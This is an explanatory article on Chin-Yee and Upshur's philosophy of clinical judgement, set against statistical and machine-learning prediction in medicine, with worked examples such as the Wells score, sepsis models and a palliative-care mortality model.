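# Benjamin Chin-Yee and Ross Upshur on clinical judgement and algorithmic prediction in medicine

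## Clinical judgement and statistical prediction before 2018

In *Clinical judgement in the era of big data and predictive analytics* (2018), Benjamin Chin-Yee and Ross Upshur argued that doctors will still need narrative, virtue-based reasoning in an age of data-driven prediction. According to his university profile, Chin-Yee is a haematologist and philosopher of medicine at Western University in Ontario, with a medical degree from Toronto (2017) and a doctorate in the history and philosophy of science from Cambridge. Upshur is a professor of family medicine and holds a chair in clinical public health at the University of Toronto. The two had already written the chapter "Clinical Judgment" for *The Routledge Companion to Philosophy of Medicine* (2016).

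Clinical judgement is the reasoning and action by which clinicians reach and convey diagnoses, prognoses and treatment choices for a particular patient. It includes deciding that a breathless woman probably has pneumonia, estimating how she will fare over the next month, choosing whether to admit her, and telling her what they have concluded. Statistical prediction is the narrower task of forecasting an outcome with a fixed rule or a fitted model. The rule can be as simple as a risk score, which adds up points for a patient's features and uses the total to place the patient in a risk group.

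By 2018 two traditions had formed around these ideas. Psychologists and epidemiologists measured how accurate clinicians' forecasts are and whether a formula does better. Philosophers and other humanities scholars were interested in what doctors do when they make sense of an illness. The two groups often meant different things by "clinical", which explains some of their disagreement.

### Meehl and the case for the formula

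Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, framed the case for statistical prediction in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of using facts about a person to make a forecast. Grove and Meehl later defined the two methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, people make a judgement after thinking informally about the facts, sometimes with a case conference. The mechanical method uses a formal procedure, such as an equation. "Clinical" here describes only how the data are combined, so a formula that includes an interviewer's rating of a patient still counts as mechanical.

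A study by Theodore Sarbin, one of those in the book, shows the usual design. In 1939 a clerk at the University of Minnesota predicted the grades of 162 new students by putting each student's high-school rank and aptitude score into a regression equation, a weighted sum whose weights came from an earlier group of students. Counsellors, most of them with doctorates, predicted the same students' grades. They had the clerk's two numbers, further test scores, an interviewer's notes, an eight-page form filled in by the student, and an interview of their own. At the end of the term, the clerk's and the counsellors' predictions did not differ significantly in accuracy.

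Meehl found 16 to 20 such comparisons, depending on how strictly one judges relevance. In all but one, the statistical forecast was about as accurate as the clinician's or more accurate, according to the extracts in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Some of the results bear on what happens when people add their own judgement to a formula, a question that matters a great deal for Chin-Yee and Upshur. In a study by Melton, 14 counsellors forecast the first-year grades of 543 students. Counsellors who knew the formula's forecast before making their own tended to do worse than the formula alone, though the difference was only of borderline significance. In another study, skilled readers of case files rated several fairly complex features of each case from a first interview. A crude index built from their ratings predicted the clients' progress reasonably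 well (a correlation of 0.52 in a fresh sample of 47). The readers could recognise the relevant features but could not combine them into a sound forecast. Their own overall forecasts had no validity, and they did not agree with one another.

Meehl was cautious about how widely these findings applied. Nearly every study was about predicting success in training or schooling, relapse into crime, or recovery from a major psychosis. Only the last is a medical outcome, and it concerns prognosis rather than diagnosis. He complained that the studies gave too little information about the clinicians' skill, and that some researchers tested equations on the same people whose data they had used to set the weights, which makes the equations look more accurate than they are. He thought Sarbin's stronger generalisation was premature.

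Later evidence went mostly the same way. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. It did substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, but a formula that merely matches clinicians' accuracy is still cheaper. In a short 1986 paper, Meehl argued that it is ethically unsound to forecast something important about a patient by the less accurate method at ten times the cost. He called it "a shabby excuse indeed" that this method feels warmer to the forecaster.

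Formulas have a weaker record in diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that the rules were rarely superior to clinical judgement in the limited number of studies then available. No rule in any comparison both missed fewer diagnoses and ruled out the disease in more patients than clinicians did. The studies tested rules on their own, so they do not show how well doctors perform when they use a rule.

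### Evidence-based medicine

Evidence-based medicine, a movement prominent from the 1990s, sought to base care on systematic research evidence combined with clinical expertise. Its proponents shared Meehl's distrust of unaided impressions. Part of the problem was that doctors had too little time to read research. In *Evidence based medicine*, an editorial answering critics who feared "cookbook" care, Sackett, Rosenberg and colleagues (1996) wrote that a doctor would have to read 19 articles a day, every day of the year, to keep up with general medicine, while British consultants reported reading for well under an hour a week.

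They left the final decision to the clinician. External evidence "can inform, but can never replace, individual clinical expertise", they wrote, because it takes expertise to decide whether the evidence applies to the individual patient and, if so, how to use it in a decision. They also counted the compassionate use of patients' predicaments and preferences as part of expertise. Defending clinical judgement is therefore compatible with evidence-based medicine, whose leading advocates had defended it themselves. However, the editorial includes no measurement of how well clinicians decide when the evidence applies. Such a measurement would be useful, since Melton's counsellors seem to have made a good forecast worse by adjusting it.

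### Interpretation and practical wisdom

Kathryn Montgomery's *How Doctors Think* (2006) is the main source for the other tradition. Montgomery argues that physicians use science, but that medicine is an interpretive practice and not itself a science. A doctor compares the patient's history and physical signs with her own experience and the published studies, and constructs a tentative account of the illness.

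Much of this is narrative reasoning, which means understanding an illness through the patient's own story and circumstances. For example, a model can forecast the chance of a stroke for a man whose blood pressure stays high despite prescriptions for three drugs. But he may have stopped taking the tablets when he lost his job and could no longer pay for them. This comes out only if someone asks and he is willing to say, and it changes what the doctor should do next. A statistician could fairly treat missed doses as another variable, but only after someone has found out about them and recorded them.

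Philosophers in this tradition usually go back to Aristotle's concept of *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, which is the capacity, gained by experience, to see what is best to do in a particular case. A prominent line of thought in the philosophy of medicine treats clinical judgement as a form of *phronesis*, and so as a virtue, an excellence of the person who has it. This is why the 2018 paper uses the phrase "virtue-based". Thornton, in *Clinical judgement, expertise and skilled coping*, likewise separates a doctor's specific practical expertise from general medical knowledge that holds in any context. He links this expertise to tacit knowledge, which people can use without being able to state it in full.

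This account is a persuasive description of how good doctors work. It is much less useful for distinguishing them from bad ones, because a confident doctor with poor judgement could describe her reasoning in the same words. Meehl's comparisons, despite their defects, scored predictions against outcomes.

### The Wells score, a rule that asks for an opinion

Some ordinary tools combine the two traditions. A pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, is often fatal if untreated. Its symptoms resemble those of many other conditions, so doctors need a way to decide whom to scan. Wells, Anderson and colleagues (2000), in *Derivation of a Simple Clinical Model to Categorize Patients Probability*, started with 40 clinical variables in a group of patients with suspected embolism. They ran a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature raises the odds of disease, on 80% of the patients.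 They kept seven items and checked the result on the other 20%. The points below follow *Suspected DVT*, a summary from NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Signs of a clot in a deep leg vein (at least swelling, and pain when the doctor presses on the vein) | 3 |
| An alternative diagnosis is less likely than pulmonary embolism | 3 |
| Heart rate above 100 beats a minute | 1.5 |
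| Immobile for more than 3 days, or surgery in the previous 4 weeks | 1.5 |
| Previous clot in a deep vein or lung | 1.5 |
| Coughing up blood | 1 |
| Cancer (on treatment, treated in the last 6 months, or palliative) | 1 |

A total above 4 makes embolism "likely", and the patient goes for a CT scan of the lung arteries. At 4 or below it is "unlikely", and the patient has a D-dimer test, a blood test for a fragment that clots leave as they break down. If the test is negative, the doctor turns to other diagnoses.

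Suppose a woman comes to hospital short of breath three weeks after an operation, with a pulse of 110. She has no leg symptoms, no earlier clot and no cancer, and she is not coughing up blood. Her pulse and her surgery add 1.5 points each, for a total of 3, which classes embolism as unlikely. The remaining item is the doctor's opinion. A doctor who thinks pneumonia is a better explanation leaves the total at 3 and orders the blood test. Another doctor, given the same facts, thinks embolism is the best explanation and adds 3 points, and with a total of 6 the woman goes for a scan. The doctor's opinion decides between the blood test and the scan for any patient whose other points total between 1.5 and 4. This effect also depends on the cut-off. An older version of the score has three bands, and both 3 and 6 count as moderate.

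In *Excluding Pulmonary Embolism at the Bedside without Diagnostic Imaging*, the study that tested the score in emergency departments, Wells, Anderson and colleagues (2001) acknowledged that the item for the doctor's opinion "was not strictly defined". They told doctors to use the history, the examination, the chest X-ray, the ECG and whatever blood tests seemed necessary. In 2001 the item applied if embolism was at least as likely as the alternative diagnosis, whereas NICE's newer wording requires the alternative to be less likely. A doctor who thinks the two equally probable would give 3 points under the older wording and none under the newer.

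The Wells score also depends heavily on the opinion item. Gibson, Sohne and colleagues (2008), in *Further validation and simplification of the Wells clinical decision rule*, examined 3,306 patients in the Netherlands. Doctors ticked the opinion item for 62% of them, far more often than any other item. With the other items held constant, patients for whom it was ticked had 3.6 times the odds of embolism. Only the leg signs had a higher odds ratio (4.3), and only 6% of patients had those signs. Saito, Tateishi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*, call the subjective item a notable limitation because two doctors may score the same patient differently. They regard such scores as adjuncts to clinical judgement rather than substitutes for it.

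A standard algorithm can therefore contain judgement, but this does not refute Meehl. The doctor supplies an impression and the rule does the adding, a division of labour that also worked for the readers of case files. Not every rule for embolism needs the doctor's impression. Ebell (2004), in *Suspected Pulmonary Embolism*, describes one by Wicki and colleagues that relies on age, pulse, surgery, earlier clots, blood gases and a chest X-ray. Wicki's group also collected doctors' unaided estimates for 986 patients. An embolism was present in 9% of the patients the doctors thought were at low risk, 33% of the moderate group and 66% of the high group. Ebell considers these figures quite similar to the rule's own.

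Doctors in the 2001 study sometimes departed from the protocol. They initially ruled out embolism in 849 patients, of whom five later developed clots. Four of those five were among the 92 patients who had received fewer tests than the protocol required. In seven other patients, doctors found an embolism by doing more tests than it required. Consistent with this pattern, Ebell advises doctors to go by whichever puts the patient at higher risk when the rule and their instinct disagree. Judgement can then raise the rule's estimate of risk but never lower it, which leads to more scans.

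### From points to machine learning

The Wells score came from a regression, but people chose the candidate variables, set the threshold for the pulse and rounded the weights so that a doctor could add them up at the bedside. The exact weights matter little. When Gibson and colleagues gave every item one point, the score sorted patients about as well as before (0.736 against 0.744, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect). In that version, two points are enough for further testing, so the woman above would go for a scan whatever her doctor thought.

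In machine learning, a computer derives its prediction rule from data instead of being given the rule. Typically the program starts with a flexible formula containing many adjustable numbers, sometimes millions. It makes predictions for past cases with known outcomes and adjusts the numbers step by step to reduce its errors. Nobody has to decide beforehand that a pulse above 100 matters. The model can process a whole scan or medical record and use combinations of features that no researcher thought to list. The boundary with older statistics is blurred, since logistic regression also learns its weights from data. In practice, they differ in that a doctor can see from the Wells score why a patient scored 6, while many machine-learning models are black boxes, meaning that their users cannot trace how the input led to the output.

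Researchers tried neural networks on pulmonary embolism in the early 1990s, but doctors soon forgot them. Gibson and colleagues think this was most likely because the networks seemed too complicated. They suspect that the Wells score caught on partly because it included the clinician's opinion.

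## The 2018 paper: why prediction is only one part of judgement

In their 2018 paper, an eight-page work of philosophy, Chin-Yee and Upshur contrast the data-driven, mathematical approaches to clinical judgement in the existing literature with the narrative, virtue-based ones. They discuss the tension between the two as accounts of how clinicians come to know things about patients. Then they ask what machine learning and big data (very large collections of records, such as years of hospital files) mean for a philosophy of judgement. They conclude in favour of a "pluralistic, integrative approach", in which narrative, virtue-based reasoning "will remain indispensable".

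Chin-Yee and Upshur set out a similar contrast in more detail in *L'impact de l'intelligence artificielle sur le jugement clinique* (2020), a briefing for the Canadian charity AMS Healthcare. Their diagram shows two frameworks that contribute to clinical judgement. The statistical framework includes evidence-based medicine, AI and machine learning, and the interpretive framework includes narrative medicine, virtue ethics and practical wisdom. They concede that the two overlap, since the Wells score includes an item for the doctor's opinion.

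The writers Chin-Yee and Upshur cite illustrate the tension. Meehl distrusted the unaided impressions that Montgomery thought essential. Montgomery argued that if medicine were a science in the positivist sense, a computer could make every diagnosis and choose every treatment, and nobody would need doctors.

In the briefing, Chin-Yee and Upshur argue that machine learning does not change this picture much. They treat it as an extension of older statistical methods, even when the model is a black box. They reason that if a risk score needs a doctor to interpret it, so does a neural network. This argument fit the tools of the time, nearly all of which did one narrow task, such as detecting eye disease in diabetics. It is less reliable as a forecast, and they admitted that future technology was hard to predict.

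Chin-Yee and Upshur conclude that clinical judgement is pluralistic, meaning that good judgement needs several kinds of reasoning, none of which replaces the others. According to the briefing, doctors use practical wisdom to decide which of the two frameworks suits the situation. This gives the interpretive framework a somewhat larger role, because doctors also rely on it to decide when to use the statistical one. A follower of Meehl would object that this leaves the unaided clinician to decide when to trust the formula.

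Chin-Yee and Upshur credit decision rules with improving diagnosis and treatment, and they blame both enthusiasts and critics of algorithms for polarising the debate. They write that doctors can no longer rely on intuition alone, but cannot rely on numbers alone either. The charity AMS Healthcare likewise expects AI to "support, but not replace" doctors' judgement, according to the web page for its briefing *The impact of artificial intelligence on clinical judgment*. Chin-Yee and Upshur worry that people will hold AI up as the model of good judgement and come to undervalue experience and interpretation.

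How strong their conclusion is depends on what "indispensable" means. The briefing contains at least three claims that could support the word:

- Patients' values and goals are hard to enter into a model as data.
- Someone has to decide whether a tool applies to a particular patient.
- Advising a patient is a moral act as well as a forecast.

Better technology could weaken one of these and leave the others untouched, so they need separate tests.

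### Values and goals as data

Chin-Yee and Upshur argue that big-data methods systematically leave out much of what doctors learn from patients, because values and goals are hard to represent as inputs. Suppose a chemotherapy drug lowers the risk that a cancer will return but can leave lasting numbness in the fingers. A violinist might refuse it, while another patient with identical scans accepts it. A more accurate forecast of relapse would not decide the choice for either of them, because they differ in how much numb fingers would matter to them.

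However, a preference that is hard to enter into a model is not necessarily impossible to enter. A clinic could ask patients to rate the possible outcomes and feed the ratings into a model, or a program could read the doctor's note of what the violinist said. Someone would still have to draw the preference out of her, and people often work out what they want only by talking about it. The claim is therefore more convincing about finding out what patients value than about using those values in a calculation.

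### Deciding when a tool applies

The briefing quotes Sackett and colleagues to support the claim that someone must judge whether a tool applies. Chin-Yee and Upshur add examples from the laboratory. Most doctors accept an automated blood count without question, but if the result is unexpected, a technologist or specialist examines the cells and counts them by eye. A machine can detect a positive bacterial culture, but the choice of antibiotic depends on the patient's allergies, immune system and any organ failure, and on the risk of promoting antibiotic resistance. Chin-Yee and Upshur accept that some tools need much less interpretation than others.

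Part of this work is statistical. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested software from Epic, a medical records company, that scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They looked for the threshold score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each of four American health systems. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a patient who scored 20 would be above the threshold at Michigan but below it at Emory. Hospitals discover such differences by checking the model against their own records, which doesn't require knowing a patient's life story.

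The remaining case is the patient for whom a well-tested model is wrong for a reason the doctor can see. Such patients certainly exist, but it is less clear that doctors can identify them.

### Does the doctor add information or noise?

Someone on Meehl's side could grant that models omit important facts and still object to doctors overriding them. A doctor who departs from a good forecast may be responding to something real, or to a recent bad case, tiredness or vague unease. If the departures are unrelated to what happens to the patients, they only add noise and make the forecasts worse on average. Melton's counsellors, for example, tended to do worse than the formula they had been shown.

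Comparing the average accuracy of doctors and models cannot settle this, because a doctor can be less accurate overall and still have information that the model lacks. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) devised a test that groups patients whom the available models cannot distinguish, then checks whether the doctor's judgements still predict the outcome within each group.

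The formal definition uses covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Let X stand for the patient's recorded features, Y for the outcome, and F for the set of models that a hospital could feasibly use. A group S is "α-indistinguishable" if every model f in F satisfies

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

where α is a small number. In words, no model's forecasts have more than a slight relation to the outcome within the group. If the doctor's calls do have a clear relation to it, the doctor is contributing something that those models miss. Alur and colleagues prove a version of this for models that give yes-or-no answers: if such models could account for everything in the doctor's call, its covariance with the outcome could not exceed the square root of α/2.

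Suppose every model gives the same 40% risk to 100 patients, and 40 of them have a serious bleed. A doctor admits 50 of the 100. If her choices were unrelated to who bled, about 20 of the 40 bleeds would occur among the patients she admitted. If 30 do, the covariance between her decisions and the bleeds is 0.30 − (0.40 × 0.50) = 0.10, and her decisions carry information that the models' forecasts lack. A new forecast could then give a 60% risk to the patients she admits and 20% to those she sends home. Its mean squared error (the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, counted as 0 or 1) would be 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the models. The gain of 0.04 is four times the square of the covariance, which is the minimum improvement that Alur and colleagues prove when α is zero.

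They applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with acute bleeding in the gut. The usual tool is the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine features, including pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin, into a total from 0 to 23. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The researchers treated the doctor's decision to admit as a forecast of a bad outcome, which they defined as an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of going home.

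| Who or what decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Bad outcomes caught | Safe patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

On average, Meehl's side does well. With a cut-off of 1 or 2, nearly as many bad outcomes are caught as when doctors decide, and more of the safe patients go home. A cut-off of 7 gives the most correct decisions, but it misses more than a quarter of the bad outcomes, and no hospital would want that.

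The researchers then looked inside the groups. They first matched patients on all nine features, but this split 2,893 patients into 669 groups, most of them far too small to show anything. So they limited the models to decision trees with at most three successive splits, using the nine features and the score itself. This gave seven groups within which no such tree should be able to separate the patients much further, although the researchers note that they cannot necessarily confirm this from the data. In the 724 patients set aside for testing, the doctors' decisions still tracked the outcomes within these groups. The highest-risk group was uninformative because the doctors admitted everyone in it.

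Including the doctors' decisions reduced the forecasts' overall mean squared error only slightly, from 0.1442 to 0.1362, and the difference was not statistically significant. The doctors' information seems to help with some patients but make little difference on average. One policy that Alur and colleagues examined would use the doctor's judgement for only one of the seven groups and automate the other 86% of decisions. It would needlessly admit 54% of the safe patients, compared with 77% for the doctors, but would catch 97.4% of bad outcomes, below the 99% expected under guidelines.

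This is evidence against the view that judgement adds only noise, but it only partly supports Chin-Yee and Upshur. The test bears on their claim about data because it can detect that doctors know something the inputs leave out, but it can't identify what that is. The doctors might be drawing on the patient's story, or on how pale he looks, which a camera could record. The test also doesn't measure values as such, since a patient's wishes show up only if they affect the outcome. It is more directly useful for the claim about when a tool applies, because it shows for which groups of patients a doctor's second opinion is worth having. A larger model with more data might still eliminate the doctors' advantage, as Alur and colleagues compared them only with shallow trees and ten inputs.

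### Judgement already in the record

Comparing doctors with models is also complicated because a model may have learned from the doctors. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, point out that medical records contain clinicians' reactions to a patient as well as facts about the patient's body. If a worried doctor orders an unplanned test, the order is a sign of danger. A model can legitimately use that sign, since the order is already in the record when the model makes its prediction. But the model may then perform well only after somebody has become worried.

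The best evidence comes from Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*. They trained models on 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals, using basic details about the patient and provider plus the charges from the first day. The charges listed the tests and drugs that staff had ordered but included no test results, vital signs or notes. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who does not (0.5 is no better than guessing). For death in hospital, the AUC was 0.89, against 0.95 for a published model that used full records. For readmission within 30 days, it was 0.71 against 0.77. The comparison is rough because the published model came from two other hospitals, but the models could evidently predict a great deal from a list of what staff did.

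They also describe how this could mislead. A doctor suspects a dangerous condition and orders a test, which comes back normal. The doctor drops the suspicion, but the model has learned that patients who get this test tend to do badly, so it still rates the patient as high risk. Someone has to notice that the forecast rests on a suspicion the doctor no longer has, which is a good example of the judgement about applicability that Chin-Yee and Upshur have in mind.

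Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found signs of the same dependence in the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Across 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, the model had an AUC of 0.87 when they counted every prediction up to discharge. This fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also excluded predictions made after staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. The model's reliance on clinicians' judgement may not explain the whole fall. Yang and colleagues warn that such a cut-off also changes which patients and predictions are included.

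However, results from the newer version of Epic's model make it hard to argue that prediction always depends on a clinician having noticed the problem first. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, where its AUCs were between 0.82 and 0.92. Counting only predictions made before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis lowered the range to 0.80 to 0.90. When the model was right, it was typically ahead of the clinicians by 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site, though a doctor may suspect sepsis for some time before ordering anything. At the cut-off that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis, so staff still had to work out which ones did.

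### Advice as a moral act

The claim about advice holds whether clinicians or algorithms forecast better. In the briefing, Chin-Yee and Upshur say that clinicians have a fundamental ethical responsibility to explain the reasons for a decision. Recommending a treatment involves showing the patient how its aims fit with her values and goals. The person who makes the decision is also answerable for it, which Chin-Yee and Upshur say is not true of AI, at least for now.

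The test by Alur and colleagues cannot assess this claim, because it needs an outcome to score. Two doctors might send home exactly the same patients, but one explains the risk, asks who will be at home that night and says what should bring the patient back, while the other only signs the form. If the patients fare equally well, both doctors get the same result on the test, although the first has treated the patients much better. Alur and colleagues say that their method does not settle ethical concerns, and that people may be needed for accountability even where the method fits well.

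The duty to advise does not answer Meehl's ethical argument for using the more accurate forecast. The violinist deserves the best available estimate of her risk of relapse as well as a conversation about her hands. The duty also does not guarantee that doctors advise well, or that only doctors can advise. Chin-Yee and Upshur note that nurses and pharmacists exercise clinical judgement too, and they treat the responsibility of machines as still under debate. Of the three claims, better prediction would weaken the one about the duty to advise the least, but that claim depends on a view about who can be responsible for advice, which accuracy figures cannot confirm or refute.

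## 2019 and 2020: what the authors say algorithms leave out

In *Three Problems with Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2019), Chin-Yee and Upshur turned from the nature of judgement to the philosophical assumptions behind these tools. They argued that data depend on theories about what to measure, that algorithms have inherent limits that affect their reliability and make them hard to interpret, and that human experience does not reduce to numbers. They wanted doctors and developers to consider these problems before bringing the tools into clinical care. In their 2020 briefing, they applied similar concerns to doctors' everyday work.

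### Data, algorithms and experience

People decide what goes into a hospital record. For example, *Improving palliative care with deep learning* (Avati, Jung and colleagues, 2018) describes a Stanford University model that predicts death. The model represented each patient by age, sex, race and ethnicity, plus counts of the codes for diagnoses, procedures, prescriptions and visits in the previous year. The diagnosis codes come from a standard classification of diseases, which hospitals also use for billing. A patient's breathlessness on the stairs at home enters the data only if a member of staff asks about it and picks a code for it.

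The codes reflect what doctors did, as do the billing charges that Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues studied. Avati and colleagues examined one patient who had a predicted 91% chance of death but survived the year. They deleted each kind of code in turn and measured how far the predicted chance fell. Deleting the record of the patient's 19 scans lowered it more than deleting the diagnosis of cancer in the liver.

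Such forecasts can still be useful. Doctors' own observations depend on theory too, since a student has to learn what a heart murmur is before she can pick one out. A model based on codes can work well as long as staff keep coding in the same way, but it becomes less reliable when the hospital adopts a new classification or when another hospital with different billing habits buys the software.

The briefing illustrates the limits of algorithms with an example from imaging, where a slight change in the position or angle of a picture can lead a neural network to a badly wrong answer. An experienced radiologist would see that the picture was tilted. Models may also do well on a hospital's old records and worse on the patients who arrive next. Chin-Yee and Upshur acknowledge that older statistical methods share this weakness, but they fear that excitement about AI makes people forget it. A doctor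 also cannot read the reason for a forecast from the Stanford network, because it passes 13,654 inputs through 18 layers of 512 units each.

Pain shows the problem of experience most clearly. Suppose two women rate their pain as 6 out of 10. One knows that it comes from a healing wound, and the other is convinced that her cancer has returned. The doctor has the same number for both but needs to have very different conversations with them. A clinic could add a second scale for fear, which might improve its forecasts, but Chin-Yee and Upshur hold that numbers would still leave out part of the experience. They are probably right, but a measurement can be useful without capturing an experience, just as a thermometer helps doctors treat a fever without recording what it feels like.

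### Black boxes

The briefing quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton on why deep neural networks are hard to explain. A network typically combines a huge number of weak patterns in the data, and the meaning of each depends on its interactions with others that nobody has interpreted either.

One objection is that doctors' reasoning is opaque too. An experienced paediatrician may sense that a child is seriously ill without being able to say why. On this view, AI merely replaces one black box, medical intuition, with another. Chin-Yee and Upshur reply that the comparison is disputed, both as an account of reasoning and as an ethical claim. The paediatrician owes the family an explanation and is responsible for her actions.

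This reply needs some care. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) cites work suggesting that people are often wrong about their motives and invent reasons afterwards. But it also distinguishes an explanation, which is an account of how someone reached a judgement, from a justification, which shows why the judgement is a good one. The paediatrician may not know what prompted her hunch, but she can still justify it by pointing to the child's fast breathing and cold hands. Those reasons are useful to a colleague, who can check them, even if they aren't what led her to the judgement.

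A good track record is also a justification, and the philosopher Alex John London thinks it is the one that matters most to patients. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. In a 2019 paper that Hatherley and colleagues quote, London argues that choosing a less accurate model puts patients at risk. Without concrete assurance of other benefits that offset this risk, he writes, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice".

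Hatherley and colleagues answer that accuracy helps patients only if doctors respond well to the output. Experts tend to reject an algorithm after seeing it make minor mistakes, and people are more inclined to reject one that seems opaque. A somewhat less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore do more good. They add that it may not always be necessary to choose between accuracy and understanding. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that simple models can match deep networks when the data consist of meaningful features, as medical data often do.

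Explaining a black box's predictions afterwards is a weaker remedy. If software highlights the part of a breast scan that led it to predict a high risk, a doctor who disagrees has little reason to change her mind. The deletion test on the Stanford model has the same drawback, because it shows that the 19 scans raised the forecast but not whether they should have.

London is right that unexplained tools can deserve trust, and Hatherley and colleagues do not want to ban them. London's condition about other benefits also leaves room for their argument. So how much accuracy is worth giving up for an explanation depends on how doctors use a particular tool, which researchers would have to learn from a trial rather than a general principle.

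### Reciprocity

Chin-Yee and Upshur take the idea of reciprocity from *The Real World of Technology* by the Canadian scientist Ursula Franklin. She uses the term for give and take between people, in which each side can change the other's assumptions. Reciprocity depends on the situation, so nobody can design it into a system or predict where it will lead. Franklin warned that machines and rigid procedures tend to reduce it by putting distance between people.

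The briefing's example is a radiologist's report. If the report fits what the clinician expected, she usually accepts it. If it contains a surprise that would change the treatment, the two of them talk, and each can change the other's view of the case. Suppose the radiologist reports a possible tumour in a man's lung. The clinician rings to say that the man had pneumonia on that side a month ago. The radiologist looks again, decides that the shadow could be the remains of the infection, and suggests another scan in six weeks. The radiologist also asks about an old fracture that the clinician didn't know about, so she asks the man about falls.

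Chin-Yee and Upshur expected laboratory automation to meet less resistance because it mostly replaces steps that never involved a doctor's interpretation. A doctor who receives a "positive" bacterial culture may not know whether a technologist or a machine read the plate. Automating the radiologist, by contrast, would remove one participant from a conversation. They concluded that radiologists and pathologists would keep a critical role despite progress in image recognition.

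This is a good account of something that accuracy tables miss, but the briefing gives no figures on how often such conversations improve a diagnosis. A confident clinician can also talk a radiologist out of a correct finding. AI is not the only threat to reciprocity, since Chin-Yee and Upshur say busy doctors already struggle to find time for these exchanges. The argument applies more clearly to software that produces a fixed result than to later systems that can hold a conversation.

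### Prognosis and the Stanford model

Prognosis is the briefing's main worked example. Chin-Yee and Upshur distinguish it from prediction, which concerns a measurable outcome within some margin of error. Following an article by John Thomas and colleagues, they use "prognosis" in a sense that goes back to Hippocrates, to mean helping a patient make sense of the course of an illness in light of her past, present and future. Such a prognosis may not include a figure, and the doctor has to revisit it as things change.

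Their example of prediction is the Stanford model, which Avati and colleagues built to find patients who could benefit from palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering in serious illness. Doctors tend to overestimate how long such patients will live, and palliative teams don't have enough staff to read every chart. The need for palliative care is hard to define, so the researchers predicted death within 3 to 12 months instead. Patients with less than three months to live would usually die before the team could arrange much, and predicting death more than a year ahead is difficult.

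They trained the network on about 177,000 patients and tested it on 22,134 others, of whom 1,606 died. The AUC was 0.93, or 0.87 for patients in hospital at the time of the forecast. At a cut-off where 90% of the flagged patients died, the model flagged 34% of those who died. In the test group, this means flagging roughly 610 people, of whom about 60 survived, and missing about 1,060 deaths. The figures may not carry over to a hospital ward, because the researchers chose the date of each forecast knowing whether the patient had died, and no forecast fell within three months of a death.

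The hospital ran the model every night on all admitted patients and sent the palliative team a list. A palliative doctor then looked at each listed patient's history and decided whether to start a consultation. When the team reviewed the charts of 50 high-scoring patients from the test group, they judged every one suitable for referral, including those who had lived for more than a year. This is encouraging, although Avati and colleagues report no similar review of low-scoring patients.

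*Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model* (Zachariah, Rossi and colleagues, 2022) compared a model's predictions with those of 74 oncologists for 2,041 patients whose cancer had spread. The model was significantly better at predicting death within three months overall, and in breast and gastrointestinal cancers, but the difference was not significant in lung, genitourinary and rare cancers. A doctor who ignored such a model would often give patients a worse estimate.

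Suppose the nightly list includes a retired teacher with heart failure, whose predicted risk is 90%. The number gives the palliative team a good reason to see her. The doctor still has to decide whether to discuss the prediction tonight, while she is frightened and short of breath, or tomorrow, when her son visits. She may want a figure, or she may only want to know whether she will get home. If her granddaughter is getting married in five months, the doctor has to explain that the forecast covers too long a period to show whether she will be at the wedding. She might then choose time with her family over another round of treatment in hospital. Chin-Yee and Upshur say that these decisions call for practical wisdom and that the answers will not come in the form of algorithms.

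A later experiment supports the distinction between having a number and acting on it. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) asked 51 oncologists to estimate the life expectancy of three fictional patients with advanced lung cancer. At first, 55% of the estimates were accurate, defined as within a third of a benchmark. After the oncologists saw a forecast from an imaginary black-box algorithm, accuracy rose by 21 percentage points, but recommendations for palliative care and for discussing future care each rose by only about one point.

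Parikh and colleagues based the imaginary forecasts on the same benchmark they used to measure accuracy, so the gain in accuracy mainly shows that oncologists will accept a number from a black box. They did so when the forecast was a range of months, but telling them only how a patient compared with their other patients made little difference.

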